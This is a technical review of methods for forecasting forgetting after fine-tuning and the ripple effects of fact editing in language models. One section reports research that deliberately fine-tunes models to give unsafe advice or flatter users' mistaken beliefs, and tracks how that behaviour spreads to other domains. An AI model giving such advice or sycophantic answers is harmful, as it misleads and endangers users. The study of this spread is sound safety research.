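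Gradients predict how much of a change carries over. If a model's output $f$ is a single number, training on $z$ changes the output for another input $q$ by about

$$\Delta f(q) \approx \frac{\nabla f(q)\cdot\nabla f(z)}{\nabla f(z)\cdot\nabla f(z)}\,\Delta f(z).$$

In the two-weight network described earlier, this fraction is 1/2. Training raised the output for $(1, 1)$ by 2, so the formula correctly predicts a rise of 1 for $(1, 0)$. A language model has a logit for every token in its vocabulary at every position, so the fraction becomes a product of very large matrices. Jin and Ren therefore replaced it with the similarity between two representations, which they took either from the base model or from a small network trained to predict the transfer.

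They also tried predicting the flips directly. A network turns each example into a vector $h$, and the forecast is

$$P(q \text{ flips}) = \sigma(h_q\cdot h_z + b_q),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $b_q$ is the log-odds that earlier corrections flipped $q$. This method needs only the text of the two examples. For the logit methods, the developer has to make the correction first to see how the logits change.

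The simplest baseline flags an old example if enough earlier corrections flipped it, whatever the new correction is. The table shows F1 scores in percent for corrections by full fine-tuning.

| Method | BART0 | FLAN-T5 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of earlier flips | 55.8 | 48.4 |
| Logit transfer, base model's representations | 43.3 | 12.7 |
| Logit transfer, learned representations | 57.2 | 40.9 |
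| Direct prediction, learned representations | 67.2 | 51.5 |

Direct prediction clearly beat the frequency count on BART0, but by only three points on FLAN-T5. Logit transfer explains individual flips well, but on FLAN-T5 it forecast them worse than the frequency count did.

The learned similarities also worked less well on unfamiliar tasks. When Jin and Ren trained the BART0 forecaster on corrections from some tasks and tested it on others, the F1 of direct prediction fell from 75.1 to 50.1. The F1 of the frequency count fell less, from 60.5 to 46.2. Without the term $b_q$, direct prediction scored only 34.9 on the new tasks, so most of its remaining performance there came from $b_q$, which captures how easily each old answer is forgotten.

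Forecasts also became less accurate over a long series of corrections, because the forecaster had learned from corrections to the original model. On FLAN-T5 Large, the F1 of direct prediction fell from 40.0 after 10 corrections to 12.4 after 200. Keeping every example flagged at any point in the series raised the F1 after 200 corrections to 23.4.

Even so, the forecasts were good enough to reduce forgetting. When Jin and Ren corrected a series of errors in BART0, the number of correct old answers fell by 9.3%. Mixing randomly chosen old examples into the training cut this loss to 5.8%, and choosing them by direct prediction cut it to 1.6%. On FLAN-T5 Large with full fine-tuning, the frequency count did almost as well as direct prediction, with a loss of 0.63% compared with 0.58%. A developer with a record of past flips could start with the count, which needs no extra network.

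### The forgetting matrix

In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) moved from single corrections to whole fine-tunes. They fine-tuned OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on 85 tasks, starting from the same base model each time. After each run, they measured how much the loss per token had risen on each of about 140,000 documents of the kind used in pretraining. The results form a *forgetting matrix* with one row per task, one column per document and about 12 million entries.

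To find out how regular the matrix is, they approximated each entry $Z_{ij}$, the damage that task $i$ did to document $j$, by a sum of $r$ products:

$$Z_{ij} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{r} \alpha_{ik}\,\beta_{jk}.$$

With $r = 1$, each task has one number for how harmful it is, each document has one for how fragile it is, and the predicted damage is their product. Every harmful task is therefore predicted to damage the same documents most. Additional terms allow for exceptions. In OLMo-7B, for instance, summarization tasks did less damage to pages from the programming site Stack Overflow, and certain paraphrasing tasks did more.

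One term explained more than half of the variance in the OLMo matrices, and three explained at least about 69%. Three terms take about 426,000 numbers, less than 4% of the number of entries, so the damage follows a fairly simple pattern. The damage to documents is also repeatable, with a correlation of 0.94 between two sets of OLMo-7B runs on eight tasks that differed only in their seed.

Newer and more capable models had less regular matrices. In a comparison on 19 tasks, three terms explained over 88% of the variance for Pythia and MPT, two older families, but about 75% for OLMo-7B and 65% for OLMo2. Three terms would explain about 16% of the variance in a 19-row matrix of pure noise. Raising the learning rate for OLMo-7B from $2\times10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ increased the share explained from 75% to 96%, because the model then forgot much more of everything.

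An experiment with rotated digits suggests why the damage from fine-tuning is harder to summarize in better models. Jin and Ren trained small networks on digits rotated by 0° to 90°, then fine-tuned them on new angles. One term explained over 80% of the variance when the new angles lay outside the original range, but only about 50% when they lay inside it. A model that already has some ability on most new tasks may be damaged in more varied ways, which would make records from old models a poor guide to how regular the damage will be in new ones.

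### Filling in the row for a new task

Suppose a developer has recorded how much, in hundredths, the loss on each of four documents rose after fine-tuning on each of two earlier tasks. After fine-tuning on a new task, the developer tests only two of the documents.

| Task | News story | Novel | Python question | Java question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Spreadsheet formulas | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
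| New task | 3 | ? | 11 | ? |

If the matrix has rank 2, the new row is a mixture of the two earlier ones, with weights $a$ and $b$:

1. The news story requires $2a + b = 3$.
2. The Python question requires $2a + 5b = 11$.
3. Subtracting gives $4b = 8$, so $b = 2$ and $a = 0.5$.
4. The forecast for the novel is $0.5\times4 + 2\times2 = 6$, and for the Java question $0.5\times4 + 2\times6 = 14$.

A simpler, additive model takes each document's average damage from earlier tasks and adds one constant for the new task. The four averages are 1.5, 3, 3.5 and 5. On the new task, damage to the two tested documents exceeds their averages by 1.5 and 7.5, so the constant is the mean of these, 4.5. The forecasts are therefore 7.5 for the novel and 9.5 for the Java question. The additive model ranks the documents in the same order for every new task, and it doesn't account for the especially large damage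 this task does to code.

Jin and Ren tested 30 randomly chosen documents, which they call seed examples (unrelated to the random seed of a run). Their factorization had five terms, so five exact measurements would be enough in principle. But real damage doesn't follow the pattern exactly, and the extra measurements average out some of the noise.

The developer must run at least part of the new fine-tune before measuring the seed examples, so the method saves most of the testing but not the training. Jin and Ren also tried measuring the seed examples after the first 10% of the steps, then using the forecast to choose old examples to mix into the remaining 90%. In three of their setups, this reduced forgetting significantly more than choosing at random.

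They scored yes-or-no forecasts for old questions that OLMo-7B-Instruct had answered correctly. Random guessing would have an F1 of 6.4%. The text-based method in the table learns from the earlier rows which kinds of text damage which others, and needs no results from the new run.

| Method | Needs seed examples | F1, familiar kinds of task | F1, unfamiliar kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-based | No | 55.5 | 43.0 |
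| Additive | Yes | 55.8 | 43.6 |
| Nearest neighbors (average of the most similar rows) | Yes | 56.9 | 44.1 |
| Matrix factorization | Yes | 58.2 | 42.9 |

Nearly all of the improvement over guessing comes from knowing which old answers are easily forgotten. Adding factorization to the additive model gained 2.4 points on familiar kinds of task and lost 0.7 on unfamiliar ones. An F1 of 58% is also far from reliable. If precision and recall were equal, 42% of the flagged answers would be false alarms, and the forecast would miss 42% of the forgotten ones.

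The additional terms helped more in forecasting the rise in loss, at least for some models. Compared with the additive model, factorization reduced the error by 22% for MPT on familiar tasks, but by 4% for OLMo-7B and less than 1% for OLMo-1B.

The matrix also covers only the examples in it. After fine-tuning on four new tasks, OLMo-7B-Instruct's score on an instruction-following test fell from 39.9 to an average of 21.0. Mixing in the old examples marked in the matrix as most at risk raised the average only to 21.1. Building the matrix requires the original training data, which the developers of many open models have not published.

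### Similarity and forgetting

If the damage follows a simple pattern, one might expect some measure of similarity between the task and the document to explain it. Jin and Ren compared four measures with the actual damage in OLMo-1B:

| Measure | Correlation with damage |
|---|---|
| Shared words | −0.049 |
| Similarity of representations | 0.021 |
| Dot product of gradients (sign reversed) | 0.061 |
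| Dot product of the document's gradient and the actual weight change | −0.003 |

All four are close to zero, and rank correlations were no better. The last counts most against gradient methods because it used the weight change from the finished run, so a wrong guess about the optimizer or the number of steps cannot explain the failure. The straight-line assumption may have failed over a whole run. The researchers also compressed the gradients by random projection, which can add enough noise to hide small dot products.

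Similarity could still matter despite the near-zero correlation. Interference theory predicts the most damage at intermediate similarity, and a curve that rises and then falls can have no overall correlation. But a developer who ranked documents by any of these measures to predict where the damage would be greatest would have done no better than chance here.

*When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (Su and Zhang, 2026) gives direct evidence that a good local estimate can fail over a full run. For each fact they wanted to protect, Su and Zhang tracked the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the most likely wrong one. They nudged the weights in eight directions, repeated the fine-tune after each nudge, and measured how the gap changed. At a low learning rate, the slopes from these measurements predicted the effects of other small nudges with correlations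 of at least 0.974. But five forecasts of forgetting built on those slopes failed on new data. In Qwen3-0.6B, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had checked.

A more modest forecast worked better. It sets an upper limit on the chance that a fact is forgotten when the same data arrive in a different order. One full reference run shows how close the fact comes to being forgotten, and the nudges show how much the slopes change during training. If that change could be large enough to cover the remaining distance, the method gives no limit for that fact. With this rule, the limits held in all 112 conditions. Without it, the method covered many more facts, but the limit failed for at least one fact in 14 conditions.

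Jin and Ren's F1 scores don't measure calibration, so a limit of this kind would be valuable for facts that a developer must not lose. But it isn't ready for ordinary fine-tunes. Su and Zhang trained adapters for 40 or 80 steps with plain gradient descent. With Adam, the effects of the nudges were no longer proportional to the nudges' size after about ten steps.

### Records of test scores

Many developers keep scores on standard tests rather than losses on old documents. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025) puts such scores in a table with one row per fine-tuned model and one column per test. It then uses principal component analysis, which is closely related to the low-rank fit, to group tests whose scores rise and fall together. If two tests have always done so, a drop on one is a reason to check the other.

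An average score can hide damage, because a model that loses eight correct answers out of 100 during fine-tuning and gains eight others has the same accuracy as before. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, 2025) therefore counts losses and gains separately. Training a base model to follow instructions produced moderate to large gains in math and logic, with low to moderate forgetting. Further training of models that already followed instructions produced few gains or losses when the dataset was small, and had mixed effects when it was large. A forecaster without any records could start with these rough base rates.

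With enough runs, a developer can predict the score itself. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more than 1,300 times with different datasets and settings, and recorded each model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They described each run by 14 properties of the dataset, such as its size and share of near-duplicates, and 10 properties of a 100-step trial, such as how steadily the loss fell. They then trained a set of small decision trees to predict the final accuracy from these properties.

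On 370 held-out runs, the typical error was 3.5 percentage points using the dataset alone and 1.5 points with the trial added. For TruthfulQA, the error with the trial was 2.2 points. But the published errors imply that MMLU scores varied widely across runs, with a standard deviation of about 17 points, and 56% of the held-out runs scored no higher than 50%. It is easier to tell badly damaged models from undamaged ones than to predict whether a sensible fine-tune will lower the score by one point or two.

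The predictor also has to be fitted again for each base model. The error was 5.0 points with records of 400 runs on Llama-3-8B, and 3.8 points with records of 450 runs on the small Qwen2-0.5B. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service might collect that many records, but a developer who fine-tunes a model only a few times will not.

### The probit line between domains

Records of forgotten examples do not help forecast a behavior that the base model hardly showed, such as giving dangerous advice. Mukherjee and colleagues looked for a pattern in how such behavior spreads from one domain to others. They fine-tuned five models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice or to flatter users' mistaken beliefs, using data from a single domain such as medicine. They compared how often each model showed the trained behavior in that domain and in others, such as home repair.

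Rates cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so a plot of one against the other tends to bend near the ends. The *probit transform* stretches the ends out. It replaces a rate $p$ with $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the area to its left. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. After this transform, the rates lay close to a straight line,

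$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate in the training domain and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate in the other domain. Suppose earlier runs gave an intercept $\alpha$ of −0.5 and a slope $\beta$ of 0.5:

| Rate in the training domain | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probit of that rate | −1.28 | 0 | 1.28 | 2.33 |
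| Half of the probit, minus 0.5 | −1.14 | −0.5 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Predicted rate in the other domain | 13% | 31% | 56% | 75% |

The idea comes from work on image classifiers. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of thousands of models on familiar and unfamiliar images. On several pairs of test sets, a straight line fitted to the transformed accuracies explained over 99% of the variance across models that differed in design, training time and amount of training data.

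*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) offers a simple model in which such a line arises. Suppose the difficulty $d$ of the questions in a test follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a model with skill $s$ answers correctly with probability $\Phi(s - d)$. Averaging over the questions gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2}}.$$

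This is a straight line in $s$ for any such test. The values for two tests of the same models therefore also lie on a line when plotted against each other, and the slope depends on how much difficulty varies within each test. The same argument applies to unsafe advice if $s$ stands for how strongly fine-tuning taught the behavior and $d$ for how hard the behavior is to elicit with a given prompt. A slope below 1 would then mean that this difficulty varies more among prompts from the other domain.

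The relation is not always linear, though. Miller and colleagues found no linear relation for models that detect tumors in tissue images. Models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% on images from a new one. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that when the data contained misleading shortcuts, the relation stayed curved even after the transform.

### Predicting a model that was not in the record

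Mukherjee and colleagues tested the line by fitting it to four models and predicting the fifth. They did this for every model and every pair of domains:

| | Unsafe advice | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Median variance explained in the held-out model | 67% | 94% |
| Median typical error | 10.1 points | 9.9 points |
| Tests in which the model's own average would have been better | 7 of 50 | 0 of 40 |

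The comparison in the last row is demanding because it uses the new model's average, which a forecaster would not know in advance. Holding out both Qwen models, so that the forecast could not use data from a closely related model, lowered the medians only to 65% and 92%. Sycophancy was easier to forecast partly because it spread almost completely. Its line was close to equality, so a forecaster could predict the same rate everywhere.

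OLMo-3 was the main exception for unsafe advice. After training on extreme sports, its line for medical questions had a slope of 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. For cooking questions, the forecast based on the other four models was off by 14 points. A developer with a new model family should check the line with a few runs before relying on it.

A forecast with an error of 10 percentage points can distinguish unsafe advice spreading to a tenth of the answers in another domain from it spreading to half, but it is too imprecise for a developer who must keep the rate below 1%. The line also requires the rate in the training domain, which a developer can measure only after training or in a trial. Each pair of domains needs its own line, fitted to models deliberately trained to misbehave.

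Most ordinary training settings moved a model along the line without changing the line itself. In Qwen2.5-14B, changing the adapter's rank or the weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero during training, altered the slopes by at most 0.13. These settings reduced the spread of unsafe advice mainly by weakening what the model learned in the training domain.

Restricting training to certain layers did change the line. The slope for home repair was 0.37 when the researchers trained only the last three layers on medical advice, and 0.63 when they trained only the first three. They also matched pairs of runs whose unsafe rates in the training domain were within two points of each other. Over all 1,450 comparisons, the median unsafe rate in other domains was only 2 points lower with the last layers, but it was 28 points lower when the rate in the training domain was at least 50%. There was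 no such difference for sycophancy. A forecast for an unsafe trait therefore needs a line fitted to runs that trained the same layers.

A forecast also has to use the same judge as the earlier records. GPT-4o marked 25.4% of 547,156 answers about medicine and home repair as unsafe under the researchers' own instructions, and 4.3% as misaligned under the instructions from Betley's study. For fully trained models, each set of rates lay near its own line. But a rate of 20% describes a much more dangerous model under Betley's instructions than under the researchers' own, so using it with the wrong line would give the wrong forecast.

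## Forecasting the side effects of editing a fact

Editing one fact in a model should usually change some of its other answers. If a developer edits a model to say that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami instead of Paris Saint-Germain, the model should also give a new league and a new country of residence. His nationality should stay the same. A forecast therefore has to cover both the related facts that should change and the other facts the edit may damage.

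### Wanted and unwanted ripples

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "ripple effects" for the further changes that an edit implies. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, has six kinds of test. The table illustrates them with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | Question after the edit | Should the answer change? |
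|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | Yes |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Yes |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince)? | Yes |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Yes |
| Preservation | Is Tyka Nelson still his sibling? | No |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No |

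The paper's abstract gives the size as 5,000 edits, but its breakdown adds up to 4,000: 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 false facts about random subjects and 1,000 about popular subjects. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 test questions on average.

Cohen and colleagues tested three methods that change a model's weights, including ROME. They counted only edits that had worked and only test questions whose original answers the model knew. Even so, average accuracy across the six tests ranged from 38% to 66%. Accuracy on subject aliasing was at least 86.8% in every setting. Accuracy on logical generalization depended heavily on the subject. ROME on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, scored 53.8% for random subjects but 5.5% for popular ones, which have many more connected facts.

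The relation specificity test gives a base rate for damage. After ROME edits to popular subjects, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA still correctly answered only 20.6% of questions about other facts on those subjects. It answered 78.0% correctly when the researchers left its weights alone and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". With no other information, a forecaster should expect a ROME edit to damage the model's recall of most other facts about a popular subject.

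When a ripple fails, the model usually stops giving its original answer. In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to LLaMA, the model declined to answer in 45% of cases (for example, by writing "unknown"), gave a wrong answer or unrelated text in 34.5%, and gave its original answer in 20.5%.

RippleEdits covers facts within two steps of the edited one. It does not test whether editing the capital of France changes the model's answers about the population of Poland.

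### How a rank-one edit leaks

For ROME, simple algebra shows how far an edit reaches at the layer where the developer makes it. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It changes one matrix $W$ in the feed-forward part of a middle layer, treating the matrix as a memory that turns an input vector, the *key*, into an output vector, the *value*. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes the procedure:

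1. Run the model on a prompt about the fact and record the input to $W$ at the last token of the subject's name. This is the key $k_*$.
2. Use gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that would make the model give the new answer if $W$ produced it at that token.
3. Add a rank-1 matrix $\Delta$ to $W$, so that the key $k_*$ now produces approximately $v_*$.

Many changes to $W$ would achieve this. ROME looks for the one that least disturbs the outputs for a large sample of other keys $k_1, \dots, k_n$, which, according to *Navigating the Dual Facets* (2024), come from 100,000 random samples of Wikipedia text. Let $r = v_* - Wk_*$ be the change in output that the edit needs. The problem is then to minimize

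$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \Delta k_i\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta k_* = r.$$

Write $C = \sum_i k_i k_i^{\top}$ for the covariance of the keys (without subtracting their mean). The solution is

$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}.$$

This is a column vector times a row vector. The pattern is distinctive enough that *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses it to identify the edited layer.

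Multiplying $\Delta$ by any other key $k$ gives the change in that input's output:

$$\Delta k = r \times \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}.$$

Every input therefore receives the same change $r$, scaled by a number that depends on the input's key. We call this number the input's share of the edit. The share is 1 for the edited key.

Suppose the edited key is $k_* = (1, 1)$ and another input has the key $(1, 0)$. If $C$ is the identity matrix, the other input's share is $1/2$. Now suppose the sampled keys tend to have larger components in the first direction than in the second, so that $C$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. Then $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$, and the share is $0.25/1.25 = 0.2$.

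The correction protects the first direction but leaves the second less protected. For an input with the key $(0, 1)$, the share rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Inputs unlike the Wikipedia sample, perhaps including computer code, may therefore get less protection.

A developer can also compute the total squared disturbance to the sampled keys, which is $\lVert r\rVert^2/(k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*)$. In the example it is $0.8\lVert r\rVert^2$, compared with $1.25\lVert r\rVert^2$ for an edit that ignored $C$. The developer can therefore compare planned edits before making any of them.

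### Prompts about the same subject

Language models of this kind process text from left to right, so the key at the last token of a name depends only on the text up to that point. The prompts "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of", "Leonardo DiCaprio speaks" and "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" therefore have the same key at the end of the name. If a developer edits his citizenship using that key, all three prompts receive the full change at that token. This helps explain why ROME damages other facts about the same subject. If the relation comes before the name, as in "The mother of Prince is", the keys can differ.

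The formula also fits a limit that the original ROME paper reports. Editing "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" does not change "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle". The second sentence has a different subject, and therefore a different key, so it needs its own edit.

### Why the share does not settle the answer

The share is exact for the edited matrix's output, but the model's answer depends on how later layers use that output. A prompt about DiCaprio's language and one about his citizenship can receive the same change at his name, yet later layers may use different parts of that change. The effect also depends on how close the model was to giving another answer, as in Jin and Ren's example of questions about losing weight.

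Other tokens in the prompt also pass through the edited matrix, and each receives its own share of the change. Methods such as MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can edit many facts at once, spread the change over several layers. An edit in an early layer then alters the keys in later ones, so shares computed from the base model are no longer exact.

### Gradient similarity

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, forecast ripples from gradients instead. For an edited fact $x$ and a related fact $y$, with questions $q_x$ and $q_y$ and original answers $a_x$ and $a_y$, their measure is

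$$\text{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big).$$

A developer can compute it before the edit, like the gradient dot products used to forecast fine-tuning.

Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2 7B with ROME and MEMIT, then measured how much the edits raised the probability of the correct new answers to related questions. This increase correlated with GradSim at up to 0.85. The results formed two clusters, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits, so part of the correlation may come from the difference between those groups.

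They also studied three kinds of failure:

- **Negation.** After an edit making DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The original and negated facts had very similar gradients.
- **Over-rippling.** When asked what language DiCaprio speaks, a model may answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic". The gradient for "Syria" as an answer to the language question was more similar to that of the edited fact than the gradient for "Arabic" was.
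- **Other languages.** In Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, edits in one language often failed to carry over to the other. GradSim between the two versions of a fact was mostly near zero.

The paper's abstract links all three failures to low GradSim, but high GradSim causes the negation failure. GradSim estimates how strongly an edit will carry over to another question, not whether it should. A developer would therefore need to treat a high score for the negated question as a warning. The high score may also partly reflect the shared answer format, which Kim and colleagues found can align gradients by itself.

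GradSim was also much less useful for forecasting damage. On the two RippleEdits tests where the answer should stay the same, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in the answer's log-probability.

### Forecasting damage from representations

A simpler measure, CLaRE, may forecast damage better. It is the cosine between the base model's representations of two facts. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, take each representation at the last token of the fact's subject, in one layer about a third of the way through the network. *PersonaEdit* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis, that inputs with similar hidden representations may share internal computations and so affect how far an edit spreads.

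Baser and colleagues chose 1,000 pairs of facts for each of three models, with one fact to edit and one that should not change. They applied five editing methods and measured how far the second fact's logits moved and how much the log-probability of its original answer changed. The table shows the range of rank correlations across the five methods.

| Model | Outcome | GradSim | CLaRE |
|---|---|---|---|
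| GPT-2 XL | Logits | 0.54–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 |
| GPT-2 XL | Log-probability | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 |
| GPT-J | Logits | 0.63–0.69 | 0.86–0.92 |
| GPT-J | Log-probability | 0.51–0.60 | 0.80–0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | Logits | 0.39–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | Log-probability | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 |

CLaRE also needs far less storage, about 16 kilobytes per fact for Llama 3 8B, compared with about 32 gigabytes for a full gradient.

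These correlations probably overstate how well CLaRE would rank ordinary facts. The researchers chose pairs that cover a wide range of measured damage, whereas most pairs of facts would probably show little damage and be harder to rank. Facts about the same subject also tend to have similar representations at the subject's last token, so some of the correlation may come from distinguishing pairs that share a subject from pairs that don't. For logits in Llama 3 after edits with the AlphaEdit method, the main results give a correlation of 0.88, but a second analysis of the same pairs gives only 0.65. That is still above GradSim's 0.44.

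Damage was small below a cosine of about 0.7 and rose sharply above it. Baser and colleagues suggest that this threshold might mark a boundary in how the model organizes facts, but they have not tested this. In GPT-J, the fact about Kate Winslet's citizenship had a cosine above the threshold with 1,257 of the other 11,426 facts in their collection. In Llama 3, no fact had a cosine that high with more than 89 others. The same threshold would therefore give a very long list of facts to test in GPT-J and a short one in Llama 3.

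Editing a fact does not always damage other facts that have a high cosine with it. In GPT-2 XL, the capitals of Denmark and Sweden had a score of 0.88, but editing Denmark's capital to London changed the log-probability of "Stockholm" by only 0.07. Other effects that the researchers list as minimal are larger than that word suggests. Editing Italy's official language to French shifted the log-probability of "Dutch" as the language of the Dutch Republic by 2.12, a factor of about eight in probability.

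For ROME, a developer could calculate the exact share as well as the cosine, and the two can differ considerably. The keys $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$ have a cosine of 0.71, but the share in the example above was 0.2 after the correction for $C$. The share also depends on which of the two facts the developer edits. Editing the fact with the key $(1, 0)$ instead would give the key $(1, 1)$ a share of 1, while the cosine would stay the same.

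### Three properties of a fact's surroundings

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied wanted and unwanted ripple effects together in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. They used five methods to apply single edits from RippleEdits to GPT-J. For each edit, they collected related facts that should change and others that should not.

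| Method | Wanted changes that occurred | Facts wrongly changed |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| PMET | 58.9% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |

The last column shows the percentage of facts that should have stayed the same but that the model got right before the edit and wrong afterwards. The total can include facts the model never knew, so the rate among facts it did know may have been higher. The average across the five methods was 64.7%. A forecaster who gave every fact that should have stayed the same a 65% chance of damage would have a Brier score of about 0.23, which a more detailed forecast has to beat.

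Huang and colleagues then measured three properties in the base model, divided the edits into thirds by each property, and compared the outcomes:

- **Key proximity** is the cosine between the edited fact's key and those of its neighbors. Damage was more common when the facts to be preserved had keys close to the edited one. Wanted changes were most common at moderate proximity and could become less common when the keys were very close.
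- **Pre-trained entanglement** is the cosine between the facts' gradients in the edited layer, much like GradSim. For most methods, wanted changes were more common when it was high. Its link with damage was weaker.
- **Neighborhood density** measures how tightly the keys of the facts to be preserved cluster together. It gave the clearest sign of damage, with denser clusters suffering more, and it had no comparable benefit for wanted changes.

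The result for entanglement agrees with Qin's finding that gradients forecast wanted ripples better than damage. The result for very close keys also makes sense mathematically. If two keys differ by a vector of length 0.1 but their outputs need to differ by one of length 1, the matrix must stretch that difference tenfold. Such a matrix can also strongly affect other inputs that vary in the same direction.

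Huang and colleagues call these patterns correlational because they compared naturally occurring facts and did not change one property while holding the others fixed. A dense cluster might, for example, contain mostly facts about popular subjects. The researchers also analyzed only GPT-J, which dates from 2021, and did not turn the three measures into a probability of damage for each fact.

They used a check before editing to improve their method. The check computes new outputs for the edited fact and its related facts, then cancels the edit if too many of those outputs fail to produce the intended answers. On Llama 3 8B, it canceled 3.7% of edits. The score for keeping the subject's other facts rose from 66.5% to 72.4%, while the share of requested edits that succeeded fell from 98.9% to 96.2%. Part of the gain is automatic, because a canceled edit cannot damage the subject's other facts.

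### Does it help to know where a fact is stored?

ROME's developers used *causal tracing*, a method for finding where a model carries information about a fact, to help choose which layers to edit. The researcher first adds noise to the subject's name until the model can no longer give the right answer. For one prompt about the Space Needle, this reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original representations at one layer or a few adjacent ones and measures how much of the probability returns.

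Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the strength of this tracing effect barely predicted how well an edit worked on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME edits in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

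However, tracing had little variation left to explain, because ROME's average success score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. A forecaster could therefore do well by learning that the last layer is a poor choice. Further experiments provide more convincing evidence. They covered four editing methods and five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. The choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Hase and colleagues found similar results for whether edits spread to similar subjects, so tracing a fact did not help to forecast this side effect either.

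They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override information from others. They tested only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

Baser's results show a more limited use for tracing. Averaged over many facts, tracing identifies a range of important layers, and computing CLaRE at the last of these gave a result within one percentage point of the best layer's. But using the layer a third of the way through the model came within 1.5 points. These findings are compatible with Hase's because Baser and colleagues used one layer for all facts in a model, while Hase and colleagues asked whether differences between individual facts could guide an edit.

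### Many edits in a row

Small leaks can add up over many edits. Suppose each edit changes the output for its own fact by the same amount and passes a 0.02 share of that change to some bystander fact. After 2,000 edits in unrelated directions, the total disturbance to the bystander would be about $0.02\times\sqrt{2000} \approx 0.9$ times the size of one full edit. If all the edits pushed in the same direction, it would be 40 times the size of one full edit. Later edits can undo earlier ones in the same way, because each edited fact is a bystander to the edits that follow.

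ROME edits to a single layer do not change the keys at that layer, so a developer can compute all the shares before making the first edit. The output changes are harder to predict, because each edit starts from a matrix that earlier edits have altered.

Huang and colleagues tested models after 2,000 successive edit requests from ZsRE, a set of factual questions. The methods also edited related facts for each request, so they made more than 2,000 changes in total. The table shows how often the models gave the intended new answers.

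| Model | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.4% | 65.4% | 97.8% |
| GPT-J 6B | 54.9% | 93.7% | 99.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.9% | 32.9% | 94.0% |

After editing with ROME, Llama 3 could also answer only 0.6% of unrelated questions, compared with 31.1% after AlphaEdit. MEMIT's success differs so much between GPT-J and Llama 3 that its results on one model would have poorly predicted its results on the other.

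AlphaEdit reduces the accumulated damage by giving a stored set of keys a share of exactly zero. In the two-dimensional example, completely protecting the key $(1, 0)$ would give $(0, 1)$ a share of 1. The method can therefore prevent a general collapse but still harm unprotected facts close to the edit. This may be why AlphaEdit had the highest rate of wrongly changed facts in Huang's single-edit tests, despite doing so well after 2,000 requests.

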